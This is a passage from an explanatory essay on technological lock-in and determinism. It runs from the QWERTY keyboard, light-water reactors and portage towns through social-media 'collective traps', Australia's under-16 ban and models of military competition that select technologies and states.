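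The Navy's comparison of Dvorak and QWERTY typists was unfair because it measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists it used the first and last test scores. For the QWERTY typists it averaged the first four tests and the last four, which raised their starting speed and lowered their final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting speed alone cut the QWERTY typists' measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a later researcher, he also ran the experiment.

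Strong conducted his own test for the US government in 1956. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak to regain their old speed. He then trained them alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no advantage for Dvorak. The government kept QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). Both experiments used people who already knew QWERTY, so they are better evidence of whether such typists should switch than of which layout a beginner should learn.

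Computers have since removed part of the lock-in. David noted that the Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed the layout instantly, so a beginner who owned one could learn Dvorak without buying a special machine. Few professional typists learned Dvorak, though many should have if it had really made people 20 to 40 per cent faster, as Apple advertised. Schools still taught QWERTY and other people's keyboards still used it, but these obstacles are small compared with such a large gain.

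QWERTY's success may have depended on chance even if the layout is good. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and computer searches to examine the layout's origins, and strongly supported David and Arthur on path dependence. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. These findings are compatible, since a layout that suited early typewriters very well can still be on laptops because typists learned it first.

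### When is path dependence a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when two formats are equally good and one wins by chance. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, they end up with a worse outcome even though someone knew of a better one and had a practical way to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the third shows a market failure, and that writers such as David rely on the much more common harmless cases to make it seem credible.

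The distinction is useful, but Liebowitz and Margolis define a practical alternative very strictly. They treat the cost of organising people to switch together like any other cost, so if it is too high, they conclude that the switch is not worthwhile, even if millions would benefit from it. By this standard, few cases can count as mistakes. The distinction also matters less for determinism than for economics, because people who are stuck with a technology they regret have lost some control over it, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the problem.

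Their account of video recorders is better evidence against strong claims of lock-in. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The two formats were technically similar, but VHS used a larger cassette and could record for up to four hours, against Betamax's two. Buyers cared about this because they wanted to record films and football games. Betamax lost its early lead to a rival that was better in a way customers noticed, but the market eventually settled on one format, as increasing returns would predict.

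Laboratory evidence also suggests that bad lock-in is uncommon. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely people were to stay with an inferior product and found no case of it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger exists mainly "in the minds of theorists". That conclusion is too broad to rest on one kind of experiment. David's explanation depended on investments that are hard to undo, and people in a laboratory have not spent years learning a skill or borrowed money to build a factory.

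### Submarines and power reactors

Nuclear reactors involve much larger investments. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite and gas. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

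Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the success of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and developed them heavily. When electricity companies wanted reactors, engineers had far more experience with light water than with the alternatives. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was entrenched.

This fits Arthur's account of learning through use, although a navy's development programme is not a small random event. It also shows how a design can spread beyond the purpose that first favoured it, in this case from submarines, which need a compact reactor, to power stations on land, which have plenty of room.

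Cowan wrote that experts considered light water inferior to other technologies. Its inferiority is harder to establish because the alternatives never received as much development, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, often with poor results. Work on its Dungeness B station began in 1965, but the station did not supply electricity until 1983. Such delays could support Cowan's view if they arose because the British lacked the experience that had made light water reliable, but they could also mean that the design was simply difficult. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada developed heavy-water reactors and still runs them.

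### Carbon lock-in

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) applied the idea to the fossil-fuel energy systems of whole industrial economies. It argued that technologies and institutions had developed together into a "techno-institutional complex" that could hold back carbon-saving technologies despite their apparent advantages. In the United States, for example, federal fuel taxes have helped pay for highways since 1956. The highways encourage people to drive, which brings in more fuel tax. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, adds that energy equipment is especially prone to entrenchment because it costs so much and lasts so long.

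But fossil fuels could persist without increasing returns, because a company that pays nothing for the damage its emissions cause will burn coal whenever coal is cheaper, even in its first power station. As with momentum, the test for lock-in is whether a company starting fresh at the same prices would choose a different technology.

Unruh (2002) suggested that escaping lock-in might require pressure from outside the system. The history of solar power partly supports this. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later greatly expanded panel production. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Governments had paid for the early adoption that solar needed, and increasing returns then helped solar instead of the established fuels. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, but power companies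 now often choose solar because it is cheap.

### Towns at the falls

Researchers can use towns to test whether increasing returns can hold something in place for a century or more. Boats travelling up many American rivers had to stop at rapids or falls, where people unloaded the cargo and carried it overland, a practice called portage. Traders and innkeepers settled at these places, and early factories used the falling water for power. Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up at such sites. Railways, lorries and electric motors later made these advantages obsolete.

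In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Bleakley and Lin studied portage sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. Many lie on the fall line, a geological boundary in the southeastern states that marks the last rapids on each river before the sea. Geology fixed the location of the rapids long before anyone built a town there, so researchers can compare a portage site with other places on the same river. Bleakley and Lin found that the sites remained important long after they were no longer needed for portage.

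Old streets and buildings could explain part of this, since people do not abandon a usable house just because the portage has closed. But buildings wear out, so if they were the only cause, the towns should have gradually lost their advantage. In an earlier draft, *Portage*, Bleakley and Lin described the sites' importance as "even increasing", although in the published abstract they claim only that it continued. They explained the result through local increasing returns. Employers and workers want to be near each other, so each group has a reason to stay where the other already is.

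The portage study is stronger evidence of lock-in than the keyboard case, because it covers many places and the original reason for choosing them has clearly gone. It does not show that the towns are in the wrong place. Richmond no longer depends on its falls, but a new city twenty miles away would start as empty land and need some other way to attract its first residents.

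## How other people's use removes the option to refuse

Arthur's model doesn't include people who would rather have neither technology. Many people in the town of 1970 might have been happy without a car if everyone else had gone without too. They bought one because other people's driving had made life without a car much worse.

### Radical monopoly

The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, called this kind of dominance a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the market for a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, people could still drink water or beer. A monopoly becomes radical when a type of product displaces what people used to do for themselves. Illich objected that motor traffic, whether Chevrolets or Fords, had practically ruled out getting around Los Angeles on foot or by bicycle.

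"Cars create distance," he wrote. In the town of 1970, shops and schools had moved out of walking distance to suit drivers. Highways that cut through neighbourhoods also make short walks longer. Each new driver adds slightly to these changes, but anyone who still walks bears the combined effect.

Home deliveries disappeared in a similar way. *Less Work For Mother?*, an American Heritage article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, describes how the iceman, the milkman, the grocer and the doctor used to come to American homes. As more housewives learned to drive, businesses found they could stop delivering, particularly during the Depression. Families that had never bought a car lost their deliveries too. Cowan quotes a time-use researcher who reported in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

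In some of Illich's other examples, the law removes the option to refuse, even if none of the neighbours has ever used the service. He complained that Mexican undertakers were getting laws passed to make their services compulsory, and that building codes set standards that a man building his own house in his spare time could not meet. *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, Cleaver's Marxist commentary on the book, blames capitalism where Illich blamed industrial production. But shops would move away from walkers in a socialist town too if most residents drove.

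Illich noticed that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them". He was right that this is partly because each driver regards the exhaust from one car as insignificant. But the loss of nearby shops gives people a reason to start driving, while pollution doesn't, because it harms drivers as well as walkers.

### The payoffs in a collective trap

To make the difference exact, let x be the share of other people who use a product. Let U(x) be the well-being of someone who uses it and N(x) the well-being of someone who goes without. Life in a world without the product counts as zero, so N(0) = 0. A person chooses to use the product when U(x) is greater than N(x), but would prefer that it did not exist when U(x) is less than zero. Both are true when

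N(x) < U(x) < 0.

This is a collective trap. Suppose life is worth −10 to a person when everyone uses the product and −50 when that person is the only one without it.

| | Nobody else uses it | Everyone else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes without it | 0 | −50 |
| Person uses it | depends on the product | −10 |

A user who quits alone falls from −10 to −50, so each user would demand 40 to quit. If everyone quits together, each rises from −10 to 0, so each would pay up to 10 for that to happen. An economist who asked users only how much they would demand to quit alone would conclude that the product is worth 40 to each of them, even though each is 10 worse off than if nobody used it.

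Pollution can satisfy the same condition. Suppose driving is worth 20 to the driver, and other people's exhaust does 30 worth of harm to each person. Drivers end up at −10 and non-drivers at −30, so each driver would pay 10 to get rid of all cars but would demand 20 to give up driving alone. They would have demanded the same 20 if nobody else had owned a car, so other people's driving has made their lives worse but hasn't made it harder to refuse. Refusing becomes harder only if the gap between U(x) and N(x) widens as more people use the product.

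The value missing from the table determines whether people can escape by agreement. Suppose using the product is worth −10 even to someone who is the only user, and the loss from going without it grows in proportion to the number of users. At first, nobody who feels this way will join. But once more than a fifth of people use the product, the loss from going without exceeds 10, and the rest have reason to follow. A few enthusiasts are enough to start this. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theory in which influencers or popular students can start the process, and "resistors" who dislike the platform eventually sign up. With these values, if everyone quit on the same day, people who disliked the product would have no reason to go back, just as Swedish drivers had no reason to return to the left side of the road after 1967.

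Now suppose a lone user gets 20. Each person does better by using the product whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone agreed to quit, each could gain 20 by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

Refusing a technology can also leave people worse off when nobody is in a trap. If, once everyone has a telephone, having one is worth 30 and being without one is worth −20, then anyone who refuses a telephone is 50 worse off than with one, even though people are glad that telephones exist. That loss matters to the argument about determinism even when people welcome the technology.

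### Appliances and the standard of housework

Housework is an example of this last kind. Schwartz Cowan asked in *More Work for Mother* (1983) why American housewives gained so little free time after electricity, running water and washing machines arrived. In the American Heritage article, she reports that time studies from the early twentieth century found housewives doing 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week, and that full-time housewives were still doing as much half a century later. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

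One reason is that the machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, according to a University of Pennsylvania summary of the book. Many families had sent their washing to a laundress or a commercial laundry. Once they owned a machine, using the housewife's unpaid time seemed more sensible, and the laundries lost their customers. Families also became cleaner. Housewives began washing two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

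When other people bought washing machines, it could become harder to do without one, because the local laundry might close and a shirt worn for three days would begin to look dirty by comparison. But Schwartz Cowan thought that nobody who had tried to wash a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back. The machines saved little time, but they removed drudgery, so their spread was not a collective trap.

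Schwartz Cowan's finding about time is also less secure than it looks. She acknowledged that the early studies were small and defined housework differently. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) estimated that women of working age did about six fewer hours of home production a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Some of that fall reflects married women moving into paid work, since Schwartz Cowan found that employed women did only about 35 hours of housework a week.

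### What students would pay to quit TikTok and Instagram

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to measure both sums in the worked example: the payment people demand to quit alone and the amount they would pay for everyone to quit. They recruited more than 1,000 American college students through a survey company in summer 2023. The main TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram sample had 235 users and only 25 non-users.

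The researchers first offered student users money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Each student accepted or rejected a series of amounts until the researchers had narrowed the lowest amount the student would accept to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was above the amount they had demanded. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because doing so could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

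Next, the students had to imagine that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate or stay. The researchers first asked which outcome they preferred with no money involved, and then how much they would give up, or need to receive, to have everyone deactivate.

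| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users demanded to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they demanded when others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without the platform | 57% | 58% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

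These figures match the pattern of the worked example. The average TikTok user was at −$24 and would have had to receive $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it was worth about −$79. For Instagram the same subtraction gives −$53. Actual non-users would have paid $65 and $39 on average to have everyone else quit TikTok and Instagram, so they also seem to lose a good deal from other people's use. (Press reports often give $59 and $28 for TikTok. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When product markets become collective traps* summarises an earlier draft with those figures.)

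The second row of the table gives less support to the idea that other people's use removes the option to refuse. When fellow students were also likely to leave, TikTok users demanded $16 less to quit and Instagram users $10 less. Staying off a platform therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as others join, as the theory requires, but users would still demand most of the payment even if fellow students left. Friends elsewhere may account for part of this remaining amount, since the Instagram respondents estimated that only 60 per cent of their mutual friends on the platform were fellow college students.

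That row also shows that the students' trap resembles the prisoner's dilemma above, in which each person wants to return after everyone has left. On average, users placed a positive value on having the platform when few of their peers were on it, and a negative value on the present situation. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore warn that helping people to coordinate may not be enough to get them out of the trap.

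Users disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept a joint exit, so a minority who strongly wanted one pulled the average below zero. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to take four weeks off, only a third wanted a world without TikTok, so some probably wanted a break from it rather than an end to it.

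The researchers ran the same procedure with 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check whether the questions were leading people to say they wanted to ban things. Users valued the apps even when the choice was for everyone to give them up, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. In a separate survey about luxury brands, 44 per cent of owners said they would prefer a world without the brand, so the trap may not be confined to social media.

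### Habit and self-control

People may also keep using something they dislike because they cannot stop. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning could benefit from quitting even if all her friends stay. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this problem through a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to use social media less for a time, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

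People who had received the payments continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. People who could set limits did so and cut their use substantially, which suggests they had been using their phones more than they wanted. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The rest has other causes, including enjoyment and pressure from friends.

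Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. For Instagram, 76 per cent mentioned the fear of missing out and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. In the experiment, students demanded money to leave a platform by themselves but would pay for everyone to leave together. Self-control problems do not easily explain this difference, because a student would have had the same help in staying off in either case.

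### Whether the sums predict what people would do

The researchers never carried out the joint deactivation. They had told students that it would happen only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up, and no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent on average, so most took the question seriously, but nobody knows whether they would have stayed off for four weeks. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who declined seem to like the platform more, although 39 per cent of the Instagram users among them said they would prefer a world without it.

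The researchers also have a stake in the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) disclose in their policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, that some of them founded Nomo, a company that organises groups to spend time away from social media together.

A more serious difficulty is that people who quit alone have benefited from it. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) discusses experiments in which people demanded substantial sums to give up Facebook but were better off in several ways after they stopped. They should have been worse off if being the only one off a platform were as bad as the students expected. Students may overestimate how much they would miss. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram users who disliked that the platform exists how they would feel as the only one to leave, 35 per cent said they would be indifferent and 18 per cent expected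 to benefit.

A mistaken fear of what they would lose can still keep people on a platform, but they can discover the mistake by leaving for a month. People who really would lose touch with friends need those friends to leave too, and experiments in which individuals quit alone cannot show how they would fare in that case. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this point about social media experiments in general, and gives an example in which the effect on a whole society is more than five times the effect on an individual.

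Networks also benefit many of their users. More drivers make a ride-sharing app more useful to passengers, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone feeling left out. Even among the students, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave together. A ban that freed the others from a trap would take something away from these users.

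### School phone bans and Australia's age limit

School phone bans come close to a joint exit, because they cover most of the people a pupil might fear missing out on. By early 2026, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, 34 American states and the District of Columbia prohibited or restricted phones in schools. Research on the effects is mixed. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils at schools that restricted phones did not have better mental well-being. These pupils used their phones less during the school day but not less overall. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida and found that test scores improved in the second year of a ban, after suspensions rose in the first. A school ban ends when pupils go home, so someone who stays off social media in the evening still misses what classmates post.

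Australia has tried something much broader. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. *Ten Months Logged Out* (2026), a review of the evidence in the Australian church magazine Insights, reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days. The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 families for two years. It found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in the first three months. But many children can watch videos without an account. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports that the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

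Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and three months after, and found a similar result. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still on restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent used a fake account, and up to 29 per cent used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover, so the law may have had a small effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

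We can learn little from these results about how teenagers would feel if nearly all of them left, because so few did. If the loss from staying off is proportional to the number of users, as in the worked example, a fall from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent would reduce it only from about 43 to 41, so a 14-year-old who obeyed the law would have missed almost as much as before. The trap therefore helps to explain why a partial ban can fail, but so does weak enforcement, since half of the children still online said no platform had asked them to prove their age.

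Some of the children's other behaviour fits the idea that they wanted their friends more than the platforms. Daily use of messaging apps, which the ban does not cover, rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots, which would have offered entertainment without friends.

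The Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable in that a law can change what people consider normal even if many teenagers break it. But unlike refusing alcohol, refusing Instagram may keep a teenager from seeing what friends have arranged for Saturday. In September 2026 Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws. If these remove most under-16s from the platforms, staying off should become easier for each of them. But the American students still demanded $39 to leave TikTok when their peers were leaving too, so the government would probably have to keep enforcing the limit even after most teenagers had left.

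## How military and economic competition selects technologies

Australia's government can fine a platform that ignores the age limit, but no authority can reliably stop a country from adopting a technology its neighbours wish did not exist. If the technology makes that country richer or better armed, the neighbours have to match it, find another answer or accept a weaker position. Allan Dafoe's 2015 theory of this situation, military-economic adaptationism, holds that competition between groups selects the technologies and societies that win, whatever people want.

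### Why the winners need not be better off

In this theory, groups such as states compete hard over many generations. A new technology lets people organise a society in new ways, some of which give an advantage. In the nineteenth century, for example, railways could carry a mass army to the border in days. A state with railways, conscripts and schools that taught recruits to read could defeat one that relied on noblemen and their followers. States with the new arrangement could take land and trade from those without it, so other states copied it. If this continues long enough, most surviving states have the arrangement, even where people would have preferred the old one.

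Each step depends on a condition that can fail. If competition is mild or brief, groups with a less effective arrangement survive. If two arrangements work equally well, competition does not select between them, and the choice can depend on habit, chance or politics.

Farming could displace foraging without making people better off. In many regions, early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the foragers before them. But farmland feeds more people than the same area of wild plants and game, so farmers could outnumber foragers and push them off the good land.

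Economic competition can do the same to firms, usually faster. A mill owner of the 1830s who kept his hand-loom weavers out of sympathy still had to match the prices of competitors with power looms. Economic competition also matters to states, because they pay for their armies out of taxes.

The theory supplies the feedback that Elster demanded and Winner did not describe. The military benefit of railways helps explain why states have them, because states without railways lose wars or copy the states that win.

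Dafoe treated this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, the theory that people produce many combinations of machines and institutions, and the environment determines which combinations last. That environment may be a war, or a group of customers or engineers with their own idea of what a bicycle is for. Social constructivists, who hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes, study selection by such groups. Their approach and the one based on military and economic competition can therefore both be right, often at different scales.

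Other writers had appealed to competition before Dafoe. Ellul claimed that a group facing skilled propaganda must reply with its own. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), argued that Europe's division into rival states made it hard for any ruler to stop innovation, because a rival could benefit from what he suppressed. Dafoe made competition the foundation of technological determinism and asked under what conditions it would hold.

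### When selection produces a trend

Competition produces a long-term trend only if it keeps favouring the same trait. Suppose one society in 100 has a certain institution, and in each generation competition raises the ratio of societies with it to societies without it by 10 per cent. After 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, roughly half of all societies will have it. If competition instead raises the ratio at that rate for ten generations and then lowers it by the same factor over the next ten, the share of societies with the institution rises from 1 per cent to about 2.6 per cent and then falls back to 1 per cent.

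European body armour went through such a reversal. Knights wore more and more of it until the fifteenth century, but armour thick enough to stop a bullet was too heavy for most soldiers, and by the eighteenth century few wore any. But the ability to feed, tax and coordinate more people has helped in almost every kind of war, so it could produce a trend that lasts for thousands of years.

A record of ever larger societies doesn't prove this. Even if societies grew and shrank at random, the largest would still tend to get bigger over time, because no society can be smaller than a few families. Comparing how often societies gain and lose complexity is a better test. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases appear more common than decreases, as one would expect if some force favoured complexity, although many societies shrank or broke up.

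### Meiji Japan and selection in advance

Leaders who have watched a neighbour lose a war can adopt the victor's methods before anyone attacks them. This is vicarious selection, in which people choose what they expect competition to reward. The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who pointed out that an animal with eyes can avoid an obstacle without first bumping into it. Ministers have little freedom to choose an option they believe will end their country's independence, although the choice looks free because they hold debates, send missions abroad and draft laws.

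Dafoe's example is Japan under the Meiji emperor. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with an American naval squadron and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Japanese knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, and within a few years they signed treaties that limited their control over their tariffs. In 1868 samurai from the western domains overthrew the Tokugawa government. One of the new leaders' slogans was "rich country, strong army". They abolished the domains in 1871, opened a railway between Tokyo and Yokohama in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876.

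Many Japanese did not want this. Peasants rioted against conscription, and in 1877 the conscript army put down a rebellion by samurai, the class most of the new leaders came from. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Korea, which began similar reforms later, became a Japanese colony in 1910.

Japan's case is good evidence that foreign pressure can transform a society that nobody has conquered, but weaker evidence that the pressure allowed only one result. The army first followed French models and later German ones, while the navy looked to Britain. In 1883 the government also opened a hall in Tokyo where officials danced with foreign diplomats. The dancing had no military use, but officials hoped that such displays would help persuade Western governments to revise their treaties with Japan. With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost anything Japan imported, including ballroom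 dancing, as a response to competition.

### A simulation of war and large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues quantitatively tested a related theory of where and when large states arose in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They hypothesised that chariots, cavalry and related weapons spread from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense, which favoured societies whose institutions could hold millions of people together.

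Their computer model divides the map into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square starts as an independent state and may have some "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that help large societies cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy. These traits burden local communities, so communities lose them much more often than they gain them. If communities lost a trait 19 times as readily as they gained it, for example, only one in 20 would have it in the long run. For the traits to become common, war has to overcome this tendency.

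States attack their neighbours, and an attacker's power is

1 + β × average number of ultrasocial traits × number of squares,

where β sets how much the traits contribute. The defender's power follows the same formula, plus a bonus for high ground. The chance that an attack succeeds is

(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power).

An attacker with a power of 10 therefore beats a defender with a power of 5 one time in three. If mountains raise the defender's power to 8, the attacker wins only one time in nine. An attacker that is no stronger than the defender always fails.

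The winner annexes the square and may replace its culture, in which case the square takes on the winner's traits and loses any the winner lacks. Military technology raises the chance of replacement but not of victory. Ultrasocial traits spread because states with more of them win more often. States can also break up, and the risk rises with their size and falls as they gain these traits.

To compare the model with history, Turchin and colleagues mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals. They then calculated how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a state in each of three millennia, which gave 7,941 data points. The table shows what share of the variation each version of the model explained.

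| Version of the model | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

The full model also produced its first large states in Mesopotamia, Egypt and north China, although these regions started out like all the others. Only four of its 12 parameters matter much, and the fit stayed at about 50 per cent or better over a broad range of parameter values.

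The model supports one part of Dafoe's theory, that competition can spread institutions that communities would otherwise tend to drop. It does not test whether competition selects technologies, because weapons spread from square to square at a constant rate whether their owners win or lose, and no square ever loses them.

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used records of preindustrial societies over almost 10,000 years to study how military technology changed. World population, connections between regions and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding all predicted this change. The size and governance of individual states played no major role. This is consistent with no single state controlling military competition, but connections between regions would also help weapons spread by imitation.

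### What else could have spread from the steppe?

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who built models of this kind himself, objected that the interpretation of the model depends too heavily on the names given to its variables. In *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?* (2014), he pointed out that an "ultrasocial trait" could stand for any resource that gives a region power, and "warfare" for any process by which states grow, including migration and colonisation. He also cited archaeological evidence that war chariots first spread in the Near East as objects of prestige and only later became important in battle. His original letter, *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013), suggested testing the reverse sequence, in which large societies come first and military technology and intense warfare follow.

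Turchin replied in *How Do You Eat an Elephant?* that his team had compared the model with alternatives, and that geography and agriculture alone produced a history very unlike the real one. But those alternatives were the same model with a part removed or its starting points scattered, and none replaced war with trade or prestige spreading from the same places. In a separate statistical analysis by Turchin and colleagues, distance from the steppe was the best predictor of where large states had stood. Anything that began at the edge of the steppe and spread at the right speed might therefore fit fairly well. Thomas suspected that the rival model he proposed would do as well, but he did not build it.

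His objection to the use of elevation was stronger. Turchin's team used it to represent how easily people could defend a place, but a high plateau can be flat and open. The team replied that elevation did not strongly predict where empires stood, yet removing it lowers the model's fit from 65 to 48 per cent.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) identifies faults in the 2013 model. The 2013 model starts military pressure along the whole steppe at once in 1500 BCE, produces thousands of tiny states absent from the historical record, and misses the sharp growth of states after 600 BCE. In Bennett's own model, a state takes land when it can send 20 per cent more warriors there than the occupier. A state splits in a civil war when its warrior class has nearly outgrown the resources that support it. Mounted nomads extort tribute, and states that face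 a more efficient army gradually improve their own.

Bennett's model explained 73 per cent of the variation, although he gave it more historical information, including where the first states arose and when cavalry appeared. The nomads in the model never conquer farmland, so they affect farming states only through how those states respond, much as vicarious selection would predict. Bennett did not need to add a separate effect for stirrups, heavier armour or siege engines, which suggests that any advantage they gave one side was short-lived. Competition can therefore spread a weapon everywhere without giving any side a lasting advantage.

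But all the largest empires in Bennett's simulations broke up from within, so success against rivals did not protect them. The model also wrongly produces a few very large states in Europe after 500 CE. This error matters because Mokyr's argument depends on Europe having had many rival states.

The Americas are another difficulty. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, thinks Turchin's framework does little to explain the Inca empire, which grew enormous with llamas and no horses. The Incas also had no wheeled vehicles and kept records on knotted cords. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies, argues from surprising cases of technological divergence that more paths are viable than people assume.

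Much of the other quantitative evidence comes from a single databank, Seshat, which Turchin helped to found. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares Turchin's conclusions with other databases and favours an account in which states form in several ways.

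### Is selection fast and strong enough?

Selection between societies is slow if it depends on societies dying out. In 1995 the anthropologist Joseph Soltis, with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, estimated its speed from records of how often groups in New Guinea had disappeared. They concluded that a single useful trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Railways spread across most of Europe in about fifty years, so they cannot have spread mainly through the destruction of states that lacked them.

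Vicarious selection is much faster, but its outcome depends on what leaders believe. Before 1914, European general staffs expected rapid attacks to succeed and trained their armies for them. When war came, machine guns and artillery killed the attackers in enormous numbers. A practice can therefore spread among competitors who are all wrong about its value. Leaders can also exaggerate a foreign threat to get something they already wanted, as in Winner's account of defence departments.

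Selection may also be weak because opponents adapt. The Dupuy Institute, drawing on the military historian Trevor Dupuy, argues that changes in how armies fight have usually offset gains in the lethality of weapons. If so, the advantage may lie in training and organisation, and two armies with the same weapon can perform very differently.

Competitors can also agree to stop competing. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships, and the three largest naval powers scrapped ships they had already built or begun. Each could accept a smaller fleet because its rivals accepted limits too, and nobody could easily hide a battleship under construction. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. Japan left the agreement at the end of 1936.

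The Tokugawa government could let firearms decline partly because it had no serious rivals and so needed no treaty. These cases are consistent with Dafoe's theory, which applies only where competition is intense and prolonged. But they mean that competition forces a technology on people only as long as they do not restrain the competition itself.

### Measuring the advantage separately

Meiji officials adopted Western frock coats as well as Western artillery, and both lasted for decades. If a historian infers from their survival alone that both must have given Japan an advantage, no evidence could ever disprove the theory that competition selects technologies. The coats may have spread only because they came from the same countries as the guns. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can slip into determinism without saying so,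 especially when they write about military revolutions.

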